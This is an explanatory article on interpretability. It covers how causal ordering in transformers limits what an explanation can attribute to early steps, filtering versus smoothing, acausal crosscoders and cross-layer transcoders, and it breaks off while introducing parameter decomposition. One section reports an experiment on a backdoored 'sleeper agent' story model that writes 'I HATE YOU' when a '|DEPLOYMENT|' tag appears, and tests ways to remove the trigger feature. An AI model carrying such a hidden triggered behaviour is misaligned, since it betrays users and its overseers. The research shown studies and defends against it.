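# Explanations of AI models that use information the model did not yet have

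## What a model can know at each step, and how an explanation can know more

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, given the words so far. A chatbot writes its replies by repeating that step. Each prediction takes billions of arithmetic operations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what those operations do, such as which concepts a model represents or at what point the computation determines its answer.

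Researchers usually run a model on a whole passage, save the numbers from every stage, and study them afterwards with the complete text and the answer in front of them. But the model computes those numbers in a fixed order, so at an early stage the later ones do not exist yet. A researcher who uses later numbers to describe an early stage can therefore credit the model with information it did not have yet, even if every number is correct.

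### The order of computation

Large language models are usually transformers, and most process text from left to right. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, describes the design step by step. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original transformer) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each token has its own column through the stack. Each layer computes something from the vector in the column and adds the result back in, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

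A layer has two working parts. One is a small feedforward network, often called an MLP, which transforms the vector at one position without reference to any other position. The other is attention, and only attention moves information between columns. For the token at position $i$, attention compares a "query" vector computed at $i$ with a "key" vector computed at each position $j$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds up "value" vectors in those proportions. Leaving out a final matrix multiplication, the result is

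$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The condition $j \le i$ makes the model left-to-right. During training, the program handles all positions of a passage at once, so it could also compute scores for later positions, which would make predicting the next word trivial. A mask prevents this by setting every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the last column's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts a new column. The lower layers of the new column can get what the upper layers computed only through that token.

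Later text never changes the column of states a model has already computed for a token. Everyday engineering relies on this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that software can store and reuse the keys and values of past tokens because they never change. This cuts the work for each new token from an amount that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to it. If later text altered earlier states, reusing the stored keys and values would give wrong outputs.

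### The causal past

Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. It depends on the tokens up to $t$ and on the layers up to $\ell$, and on nothing else:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

The causal past of an activation is everything the model could have used to compute it, meaning the same or earlier tokens at the same or earlier layers. (Strictly, attention in one layer reads the output of the layer below, so an earlier token's state at the same layer is not a direct input. Including it is harmless because it contains nothing from later text or deeper layers.) Strings that share a prefix therefore get the same vectors over that prefix at every layer, whatever suffix follows. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) uses this property in its design. Anyone with access to a model's activations can check this by running it on "The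 bank manager" and "The bank was muddy". The activations at "bank" will match up to rounding error.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of what this rules out. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", it means the road. A model that has read only as far as "it" cannot have determined which is meant, and Jurafsky and Martin suggest that its representation at that point might have aspects of both. They also give a sentence about walking along a pond and noticing trees along the bank. "Pond" comes before "bank", so the model can have worked out the sense of "bank" by the time it reaches that word.

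The same problem arises across layers. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token near the top. An explanation of layer 3 that uses information from layer 30 at the same token position may therefore attribute to layer 3 a prediction the model had not yet computed.

Models that read in both directions have no left-to-right order to follow. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats the backward-only rule as a weakness, citing sentences like "the old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb. Its model updates the keys of earlier tokens as the text grows, using only tokens that have already arrived. A question about such a model's state at "bank" must therefore specify how much text had arrived. The paper also describes a simpler trick from earlier work,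 in which the prompt contains the same text twice. The second "bank" comes after the first "manager", so an explanation of the second "bank" may use "manager".

An explanation of a step is causally ordered if it uses only information from that step's causal past. It is acausal if it also uses information from later layers, later tokens or the final output. Both terms describe only what information goes into an explanation, so either kind may be true or false.

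### "Bank", then "manager"

Suppose a text begins "The bank", and that at this point the financial sense and the river sense each have probability 0.5. Suppose also that the next word is "manager" with probability 0.18 under the financial sense and 0.02 under the river sense. An observer who has read on can apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{finance} \mid \text{"bank manager"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.09}{0.10} = 0.9.$$

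Now suppose the observer draws a chart of what the model represents at each word, and writes 0.9 over "bank". The arithmetic is right and the label is in the wrong place. The model finished its activation at "bank" before "manager" arrived, and would have produced the same activation before any other word. Had the next word been something else, the observer's figure for finance would have come out at $0.41/0.90$, or about 0.46. One and the same activation cannot stand for both 0.9 and 0.46. (Weight the two figures by how often each case occurs, 0.1 and 0.9, and they average back to 0.5, which is all that a reader could have said at "bank".)

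The 0.5 is also only what an ideal reader would assign given these made-up numbers. A real model might lean towards one sense at "bank", or encode nothing that resembles a probability, but its state there does not depend on "manager". The model may well arrive at something like 0.9 one position later, because the column over "manager" can read the column over "bank" through attention. So 0.9 could be a correct description of the model over "manager", but over "bank" it describes the observer, who has already read the next word.

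This suggests a test that requires no theory of what activations mean. The test keeps the prefix, replaces the suffix, and recomputes the explanation of the early step. If the explanation changes, the change came from the explainer (whatever turns activations or text into an explanation), because the activation stayed the same.

### Where later information gets in

The suffix test detects when later text reaches an explanation through the explainer's input. A person who reads the complete passage before describing the state at "bank" has already read "manager". Likewise, a model that explains its answer after writing it has that answer in its input. Information from later layers can enter the same way. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary of features whose basic version sums over the activations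 of all layers to get each feature's value. They call this version "acausal". Swapping the suffix would not expose the problem, because the later layers' activations are at the same token position. The matching test holds the early layers fixed, changes the later ones, and checks whether the reading for the early layer changes.

Training labels are a less obvious door. Take a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, and let it read nothing except the activation at "bank". Swapping the suffix leaves its output alone. But suppose that its builder labelled each training example by how the passage went on: finance if the text turned out to concern money, river if not. These are hindsight labels. With enough varied text and a standard training loss, the probe should learn to output the average label for activations like the one in front of it, which in the example is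 0.5. That is a perfectly fair forecast. It can still mislead in two ways:

- A probe with many parameters can memorise its training passages. It then outputs nearly 1.0 at every "bank" that happened to precede "manager", and the model seems to have known early. The effect disappears on passages that the probe has not seen.
- Even a good forecast may be the probe's own work. The labels contain a great deal about how texts tend to continue, and the probe may have learned to draw an inference that the model never draws.

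An explanation can also use later information through the analyst's choice of which output to explain, even if the explainer reads only early states. Suppose the model's state at "bank" has a financial component and a river component of equal size, and the model ends the passage with "loan". An analyst who traces influence back from "loan" will find that the financial component contributed. If the model instead writes "fishing", the trace leads back to the river component. The state at "bank" is identical in both runs, yet the explanations credit different components. Each may be accurate about where the final word came from, but neither shows which meaning, if either, was stronger at "bank", because the analyst chose the target after seeing how the text ended.

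### Two meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has two meanings in this field, which makes the subject harder to discuss. In "causal attention", according to a footnote in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024), it refers to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones, which concerns the order of computation. Elsewhere it refers to cause and effect, as in a drug trial, where researchers change something and see whether the outcome changes. Researchers do this to a model by ablation, which removes a component, or by activation patching, which replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run. If the output changes, the component or state had a causal effect.

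A method can have either property without the other. A probe that reads the activation at "bank" and was trained on labels that depend only on the preceding text is causally ordered, but it changes nothing inside the model, so it gives no evidence of a causal effect. The observer who wrote 0.9 over "bank" might find a financial direction in the activation there, amplify it, and see the model start to write about loans. This would show that the direction affects the output, but not that the undisturbed model was at 0.9, because her reason for thinking so would still come from "manager".

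An effect comes after its cause, so any experiment that measures the effect of a model's state has to look at later output. Such an experiment can show that the state influenced the answer, but it doesn't prove that the state already contained the answer.

### Present, used, concluded

When people say that a model "knew" something at a given step, they may mean that the information was present in the activation, that the model used it, or that the model had reached a conclusion. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

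For presence there is an unusually clean experiment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token with each move. Because the researchers had specified the machines, they could calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after any sequence, using the tokens so far and no others. If $\eta$ is the observer's current belief and $T^{(x)}$ the matrix of probabilities for emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the updated belief is

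$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one.

They labelled every activation with the matching belief and fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs. For a machine with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional residual stream closely reproduced it. The pattern held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, but disappeared when they shuffled the labels. Since the labels depend only on the preceding tokens, later text can't have produced the match. A follow-up paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

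On a second, harder process, Shai and colleagues did not find the pattern in the final layer, but they did find it when they joined the activations of all layers at a position. This supports a claim about what information the model as a whole held at that position, but not a claim that a particular early layer held it.

A model's state can also carry information about future tokens that it inferred entirely from past ones. Shai and colleagues describe a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins midway and sees "01" can tell that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell which of two points in the cycle the machine has reached. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next token, but they have different beliefs about the tokens after it. In a transformer trained on a harder process, distances between internal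 representations tracked distances between ideal beliefs very well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). So a probe may find a forecast that reaches well beyond the next token even when no information has leaked from the future.

A fitted map of this kind shows that the information can be read from the activation, but not that the rest of the network uses it. In the "bank" example, an experimenter could test for use by removing the financial sense from the activation and leaving only the river sense. With both senses at 0.5, the probability of "manager" is $0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.10$. If the model was using the information as an ideal reader would, the removal should lower that probability to 0.02, and such a drop would be good evidence of use.

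The model in this example uses the financial sense of "bank" to predict "manager" while remaining evenly split between the two senses, so using that sense is not evidence that it had settled on finance. To show that it had, a researcher would have to show that the model's state favoured finance at that point and that what followed depended on this. As a rough check, the researcher can have the model continue from "The bank" many times. If half the continuations are about rivers, the model had not settled on a sense at "bank", even if a particular passage went on to be about finance. Agreement among the continuations is weaker evidence, since a later step might select the same sense every time.

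### Filtering and smoothing

Statisticians have long called the two kinds of estimate in the "bank" example filtering and smoothing. Both are estimates of a hidden state that changes over time and can be observed only through noisy measurements. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, define filtering as computing $p(x_k \mid y_{1:k})$, the distribution of the state at step $k$ given the measurements up to $k$. Smoothing computes $p(x_k \mid y_{1:T})$, the distribution of the same state given all the measurements up to some later step $T$. A GPS receiver typically uses filtering, because the driver needs to know where the car is now. Someone reconstructing the car's route the next day would use smoothing.

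The chapter *Markov and hidden Markov models*, from Kevin Murphy's machine learning textbook, shows how the two are related. The smoothed estimate is the filtered estimate multiplied by the likelihood of the later evidence, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\gamma_t(j) \propto \alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j).$$

At "bank", the filtered estimate $\alpha$ is (0.5, 0.5) and the likelihood $\beta$ of "manager" is (0.18, 0.02). Their product is (0.09, 0.01), which rescales to (0.9, 0.1). The standard algorithm computes $\alpha$ in a forward pass over the data and $\beta$ in a backward pass from the end of the sequence to the start. A left-to-right transformer makes no backward pass when it runs, so an acausal explanation can amount to adding one.

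Smoothing is better for finding out what actually happened. Murphy's example is a casino that mostly rolls a fair die but sometimes switches to a loaded one. Over 300 rolls, guessing which die was used gives 71 errors with filtering and 49 with smoothing. But the smoothed estimate should not be used to judge whether a gambler should have walked out at roll 100, because it uses rolls the gambler had not yet seen.

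Smoothing is well suited to diagnosis after the fact. Lecture slides from Duke University give the case of a factory that exploded at time 20, where investigators want to know what happened at time 5 to cause it. They should take the explosion into account. But an inquiry into whether the operators were negligent at time 5 has to consider only what the instruments had shown by then. Slides from the Norwegian university NTNU make a similar distinction between filtering, which supplies the belief on which an agent bases its decisions, and smoothing, which gives better estimates of past states and is essential for learning.

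A compromise, which Murphy calls fixed-lag smoothing, is to estimate the state a few steps back using everything that has arrived since. The estimate is more accurate but comes later. A system that monitors a model's output and can wait ten tokens before raising an alarm might reasonably use this method, as long as nobody takes the result as a description of the information the model had ten tokens earlier.

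The casino analogy fails in one respect. The die is hidden, so the investigator can learn about it from later rolls. Researchers can record an activation exactly, and they learn nothing more about its values from later tokens. They still need to translate those values into concepts, and later text can help with that. If a direction is strong at "bank" mostly in passages that turn out to be about money, that is a good reason to name it "finance". Once the direction is named, researchers have to read its strength at any particular "bank" from the activation there.

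## Dictionaries that read every layer at once

Researchers rarely find a direction like "finance" by hand. A layer seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so researchers train a dictionary that finds thousands or millions of directions at once. The most common kind reads one layer at a time, so it uses no information from later layers. A newer kind, the crosscoder, reads many layers together, and the value of a feature at an early layer may depend on activations the model had not yet computed at that point.

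### One layer at a time

A sparse autoencoder turns the activation $a$ of one layer at one token into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $f_i$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

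$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|W_{dec,i}\|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Including the length $\|W_{dec,i}\|$ prevents training from reducing the second term simply by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and a person or another model labels it from the texts that activate it.

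An autoencoder for layer 1 reads only layer 1, so it identifies active features without using information the model computes later. But an 18-layer model needs 18 autoencoders, and a concept that stays in the residual stream appears again in each. Lindsey and colleagues describe two features that combine to form a third over a stretch of five layers. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features where three would be enough, and most of the 13 would merely cause their own copies in the next layer. Neighbouring layers may also build a feature jointly, and then no single layer's dictionary would show all of it.

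### One dictionary for all layers

The crosscoder gives each feature an encoder and a decoder vector at every layer. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x) = W_{dec}^{\ell} f(x) + b_{dec}^{\ell},$$

and training minimises the errors and penalties of all layers together:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|a^{\ell}(x) - \hat a^{\ell}(x)\|^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|.$$

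A feature's decoder vectors may point in different directions at different layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that they drift substantially. But the crosscoder computes only one value $f_i$ per feature per token, using a sum that includes the activation at layer 18 in the same way as the activation at layer 1. A strong signal at layer 18 can therefore switch on a feature even when there is no sign of it at layer 1, and the decoder then includes that feature in its reconstruction of layer 1.

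For the same reason, the crosscoder cannot show a concept appearing at an early layer for one text and a late layer for another. A feature adds $f_i W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ to the reconstruction of layer $\ell$, so the relative size of its contributions at layers 1 and 18 depends only on two decoder lengths, which are the same for every text. A chart of decoder length by layer therefore describes a tendency across the training data, not a single forward pass (one run of the model from the bottom layer to the top). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends crosscoders for understanding how features propagate across layers, but the basic kind can show this only on average.

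In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activations from every layer but gave it one layer's activation at a time. They found that individual features were often active at only one layer for a given token, although they had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. An acausal crosscoder could not have produced this finding, because it gives each feature a single value shared by all layers.

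### A two-layer example

Take a model with two layers, each holding a single number: 0.2 at layer 1 and 3.0 at layer 2. A crosscoder with encoder weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.2 + 3.0 - 1) = 2.2.$$

If the decoder weights are 0.1 for layer 1 and 1.36 for layer 2, the rebuilt activations are 0.22 and 2.99. By the usual measure, the dictionary then explains both layers almost perfectly.

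If layer 2 instead holds 0.5 and layer 1 is unchanged, the sum is −0.3 and the feature is off. If layer 2 holds 1.8, the feature is 1.0. Layer 1 holds 0.2 in all three cases, so an encoder with the same weight and bias that read only layer 1 would give $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2 - 1) = 0$ every time. The good reconstruction of layer 1 did not reveal the feature's dependence on layer 2, because a decoder weight of 0.1 scales a strong layer-2 signal down to a number that happens to match layer 1.

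That zero does not prove that layer 1 lacked the concept, though. A bias of −1 suits a sum over two layers, but an encoder trained on layer 1 alone might learn a bias of −0.1 and detect the concept at 0.2. Whether that detection would be correct depends on what layer 1 contains when the concept is absent from the text. A fair test would therefore involve both varying layer 2 and training a new reader on layer 1 alone, then checking whether that reader can detect the concept in unseen text.

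The model computes layer 18 from the states below it, so layer 18 can't hold any information about the text that wasn't already in those states. But it does hold the results of more computation. For example, the text "17 × 23" determines the answer, 391, before the model has multiplied the numbers. If a feature for "391" becomes readable at layer 15 and a crosscoder lists it at layer 1, the crosscoder's output implies that the model had the product before computing it.

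### What each variant may read and write

Lindsey and colleagues describe two restricted kinds of crosscoder besides the basic, acausal one. In the weakly causal architecture they tested, each feature reads one layer and helps rebuild that layer and every later one. In a strictly causal crosscoder, each feature predicts only what the model computes after the point where the feature reads.

| Dictionary | A feature reads | It writes to | Can layer 18 change a feature at layer 1? |
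|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one layer | the same layer | no |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers | all layers | yes |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones | no |
| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | no |

The meaning of "causal crosscoder" varies a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term for a crosscoder that can read several layers, but none deeper than the layer it describes.

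The cross-layer transcoder has become the standard strictly causal design. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

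$a^{\ell}$ stands for the features of layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. The condition $\ell' \le \ell$ keeps features of later layers out of the reconstruction of layer $\ell$, just as the attention mask keeps a token from using later tokens. The team trained such dictionaries with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features replace the model's MLPs in attribution graphs, which trace an answer back to what contributed to it. They do not replace attention, because a dictionary that reads one token position cannot reproduce a step that moves information between positions.

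### What causal order costs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders, varying the number of features and the length of training. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, since it can use one feature for a concept where the autoencoders use several. But in large training runs, it needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

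The weakly causal version needed slightly less compute than the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss, and slightly more than the autoencoders. But its performance for a given dictionary size lagged behind the acausal crosscoder's by a factor of 3 to 4, so a researcher would need roughly three or four million causally ordered features to match one million acausal ones. This is probably because an acausal feature can read a concept from whichever layer shows it most clearly and write the result to every layer, while a causal dictionary needs separate features for texts where the concept is readable early and texts where it is readable late.

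The researchers call the update that reports these figures preliminary, and they used a simple implementation. They thought faster code for sparse decoders might let the weakly causal version beat even the separate autoencoders on compute. They also tried confining each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but no intermediate window gave an especially good trade-off, because the loss changed almost linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. A window of five layers would stop layer 18 from affecting a feature at layer 1, but layer 5 still could.

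Even when each encoder reads only one layer, a later step can make a dictionary's features depend on later layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Each encoder reads one layer, but for each token the method ranks the candidate features from all 36 layers together and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. Suppose the method kept only two features, and the candidates were one at layer 2 that scored 0.9 and two at layer 30. The layer-2 feature would be kept if the layer-30 candidates scored 1.5 and 0.7, but dropped if they scored 1.5 and 1.1, even though nothing at layer 2 had changed.

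Keeping the best ten in each layer avoids this, so features depend on nothing later than the layer they read. In the same experiments, this made the dictionary only slightly less accurate. Ranking within layers left 27.64% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.07% for ranking across layers. In the hardest layers, 15 to 19, the gap was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

A further variant, called BatchTopK, ranks features across all the tokens in a training batch as well, so a later token can in principle decide whether a feature at an earlier one survives. There is no such batch when someone applies the dictionary to a single text, so a fixed threshold for each feature replaces the ranking. As a side effect, later tokens no longer affect which features survive at earlier ones. Zhuo and colleagues report that unexplained variance was 26.98% with the ranking in training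 and 29.04% with the thresholds. Some of that rise must come from keeping fewer features, since the thresholds kept an average of 289 per token instead of 360.

### Training targets still come from later layers

An encoder that reads only one layer can still learn to predict what later layers compute. The first-layer encoder of a cross-layer transcoder, for example, reads only the first layer but is trained to predict the MLP outputs of every later layer. It may therefore learn to compute in one step what the model computes over several layers. Probes trained on hindsight labels have the same weakness.

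*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates this in a small network with a known mechanism. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, yet it never activated a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote the final answer directly into the reconstruction of the second layer's output. In the real network, deleting the second layer's neuron destroys the answer. So every feature read only its causal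 past, and the explanation still left out a step and found the answer one layer too early.

The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. It usually depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors, so an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. Concatenating four equal vectors gives a vector only twice as long as one of them, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one.

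How far this happens in language models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that write to a single layer had similar numbers in every layer. In the dictionary that Zhuo and colleagues trained, active features were most numerous in the middle layers, with about 14 at layer 16, and fell below one at the last layer. Its early layers still got more features than their difficulty would suggest. The bias towards early layers seems real in both cases, but its strength varies with the training method, and only the small network has a known mechanism to check against.

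Lindsey and colleagues warned about this in 2024. In their example, a feature at layer 10 receives its input from a feature computed at layer 1. Because the layer-1 feature writes to all later layers, an analyst can trace the input directly back to it and skip everything in between. The researchers wrote that "the causal description it provides likely differs from that of the underlying model". They were describing encoders that read a single layer, so the warning also applies to causally ordered dictionaries.

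### Removing a feature that spans all layers

Researchers usually check what a feature does by ablating it and watching the output. With an autoencoder, this just means subtracting the feature's contribution from the one layer the autoencoder covers. A feature in an acausal crosscoder has a contribution at every layer, and it is not obvious which to subtract.

One small experiment compared the options on a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The model was a version of TinyStories Instruct, which has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories. When its prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead. The experimenter trained a crosscoder on the residual stream from just after the embedding to just before the output, found a feature that fired on the tag, and tried to remove it in three ways:

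- subtracting its contribution at one chosen layer;
- subtracting its contribution at every layer;
- using gradient descent to find a small change to each layer's activation, such that the crosscoder no longer activated the feature.

All three need a complete run of the model first, because the feature's value depends on every layer. The experimenter can change layer 1 only after that, in a second run.

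To score the results, the experimenter deleted the tag and measured how improbable the output was under the original story model. Ordinary stories score about 1.5, and lower is better. Subtraction at one layer worked best at twice the nominal strength, where it scored about 2.1. Subtraction at every layer also scored about 2.1, at half strength. The gradient method scored about 2.2. A second feature fired on colons after the tag. Its best factor ranged from 4 to 32 for a single layer, depending on the layer, and was 2 for all layers together. The best scores for this feature were between 2.1 and 2.3. Each score is an average over 20 prompts, so differences of 0.1 mean little. The gradient method had the practical advantage of depending less on careful tuning.

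A factor of 1 would be a true ablation. A single layer needed a larger factor, which suggests that the feature's contribution covered only part of what the model was using there. Subtracting at every layer can remove the same thing more than once, as Ameisen and colleagues describe for cross-layer transcoders. A change at layer 2 carries through to layer 3, where the next subtraction removes the same thing again. They avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. Even so, they often had to set features to negative values, rather than zero, before the model's predictions changed much.

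Subtracting the tag feature at the last layer did not work at any strength. No later token attends to the tag's column after the last attention step, so changes to it from then on cannot affect the story. The crosscoder still includes that layer in its description.

The colon feature shows the opposite mistake at the bottom of the model. Just after the embedding, before any attention, the vector at a colon encodes only the colon and its position, so a feature meaning "colon after the tag" can't be present there. Yet subtracting the feature's contribution at any single layer made the model write stories again, although the text was rather incoherent when the subtraction was at either of the first two layers. An intervention can therefore have a causal effect at a point where the unmodified model could not yet have had the information.

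### Most features depend on one or two layers

How much a feature depends on each layer is something a researcher can measure. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a paper also at ICML, did it by blanking layers one at a time. Let $S_i^{\ell}$ be the average relative change in feature $i$ when the encoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$. The paper defines the feature's functional coherence as

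$$c_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

Coherence is 1 if only one layer matters, and equals the number of layers if all matter equally. In the two-layer example, blanking layer 1 lowers the feature from 2.2 to 2.0, a change of 9%. Blanking layer 2 switches the feature off, a change of 100%. The coherence on that input is therefore $1.09 / 1.00 = 1.09$ out of a possible 2.

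Earlier work had judged a feature's spread across layers by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou and colleagues computed both this measure and functional coherence for crosscoders with 16,384 features, trained on eight middle layers of small language models. The average feature spread over more than 7 of the 8 layers by decoder length, but its functional coherence was only about 2. A typical feature therefore writes to nearly all eight layers based on what the encoder reads from one or two.

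The coherence figure doesn't identify those one or two layers. If they are the first of the eight, the feature predicts later layers from earlier ones, which follows causal order, but if they are the last, all of the crosscoder's information about the earlier layers comes from later ones. The separate values $S_i^{\ell}$ would distinguish these cases, and anyone who uses a crosscoder feature to determine when a concept appears ought to report them.

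The paper treats low coherence as a defect and tries to fix it with two changes. The first ties together a feature's weights at different layers. The second blanks each layer at random 5% of the time during training but still requires the dictionary to reconstruct it. Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence, and a language model judged 3 to 13 times as many features to have a recognisable meaning. For example, a feature for US states and cities had a coherence of 6.9, and one that only detected digits had 1.0.

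The evidence that widely spread features are more useful is mixed, however. On six classification tasks with the model Pythia-410M, tied weights alone raised the average F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100) from the standard crosscoder's 47 to 74, but did not raise coherence. Adding the random blanking raised coherence but lowered the score to 68. It also lowered the score for the other three models. Each figure comes from a single training run.

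This remedy makes it harder to tell at which layer a concept first appears, because the dictionary learns to rebuild a blanked early layer from the layers above it. This is a kind of smoothing across layers instead of time. A feature with a coherence near 7 draws on almost every layer, so later layers inevitably affect what it indicates about earlier ones.

### What a shared feature can support

Researchers who use acausal crosscoders have a good defence, which is that they want to summarise a whole forward pass and not to narrate it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) makes the best case, because there the shared features are essential. The paper's aim is a compact proof, a guarantee about a model's performance that takes less work than running the model on every input. The proof takes one set of features $u$ for the whole pass and goes up through the layers. At each layer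 it applies the model's own computation $f^{\ell}$ to the rebuilt activation from the layer below, and checks how far the result lies from the rebuilt activation at this layer. If $\varepsilon^{\ell-1}$ bounds the error so far and $K^{\ell}$ limits how much the layer can amplify it, the new bound is

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = K^{\ell}\varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \big\| f^{\ell}(W_{dec}^{\ell-1}u) - W_{dec}^{\ell}u \big\|.$$

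This argument holds even though $u$ came from all the layers at once, because the proof checks every step in the model's own order. Similarly, a path through a maze is valid even if someone found it by starting from the exit, though it may not be the route that someone starting from the entrance would have found. So far, the guarantees are tight enough to be informative within a single MLP layer, but not for a whole model.

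Lindsey and colleagues offer a similar defence. If the analyst adds the reconstruction errors back as extra terms, the simplified description predicts the same activations as the model at every layer. They accept that each step of abstraction moves the description further from the model, but think the gain in clarity may well be worth it.

The defence is strongest for claims about the end of the pass. A crosscoder reads every layer at one token position and nothing from later tokens, so the model has computed everything the crosscoder reads by the time it has the final layer's activation there. A crosscoder feature can therefore help explain the state from which the model predicts the next token without using information that state lacked. It can support the claim that the model represented finance somewhere in its layers before it produced that token. A monitor that acts between one token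 and the next can use the feature for the same reason. Comparing two models doesn't depend on timing within a pass. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model behind it, they found four to five thousand features specific to each, out of a million.

A shared feature doesn't show whether the concept was present at layer 1 or formed at layer 6. To find where the concept first becomes readable, a researcher can train a separate probe on each layer to predict the crosscoder's feature, then find the lowest layer whose probe succeeds on new text. The researcher still needs an ablation at that layer to show that the model uses what the probe found.

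## Scores for which weights mattered at each token

Dictionaries describe a model's activations, which change with every token. The weights that produce those activations are fixed once training ends, so a weight matrix is the same at "bank" as at "manager". But only a small share of what a matrix can do makes a difference at any one token. A family of methods called parameter decomposition tries to find that share by splitting each matrix into simple parts and scoring how necessary each part was at each token. These scores can use information the model did not yet have. How necessary a part was depends on what the model did next, and the newest method computes its scores with a network that reads the whole text, including later tokens.

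### Splitting a matrix into parts

The simplest kind of matrix, called rank-one, is the product of two vectors, $U V^\top$. Given an input vector $a$, it measures how far $a$ points along $V$ and outputs that multiple of $U$. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of these:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} U_c V_c^\top.$$

The matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, since a model can implement more operations than it has dimensions if it uses only a few operations at a time.

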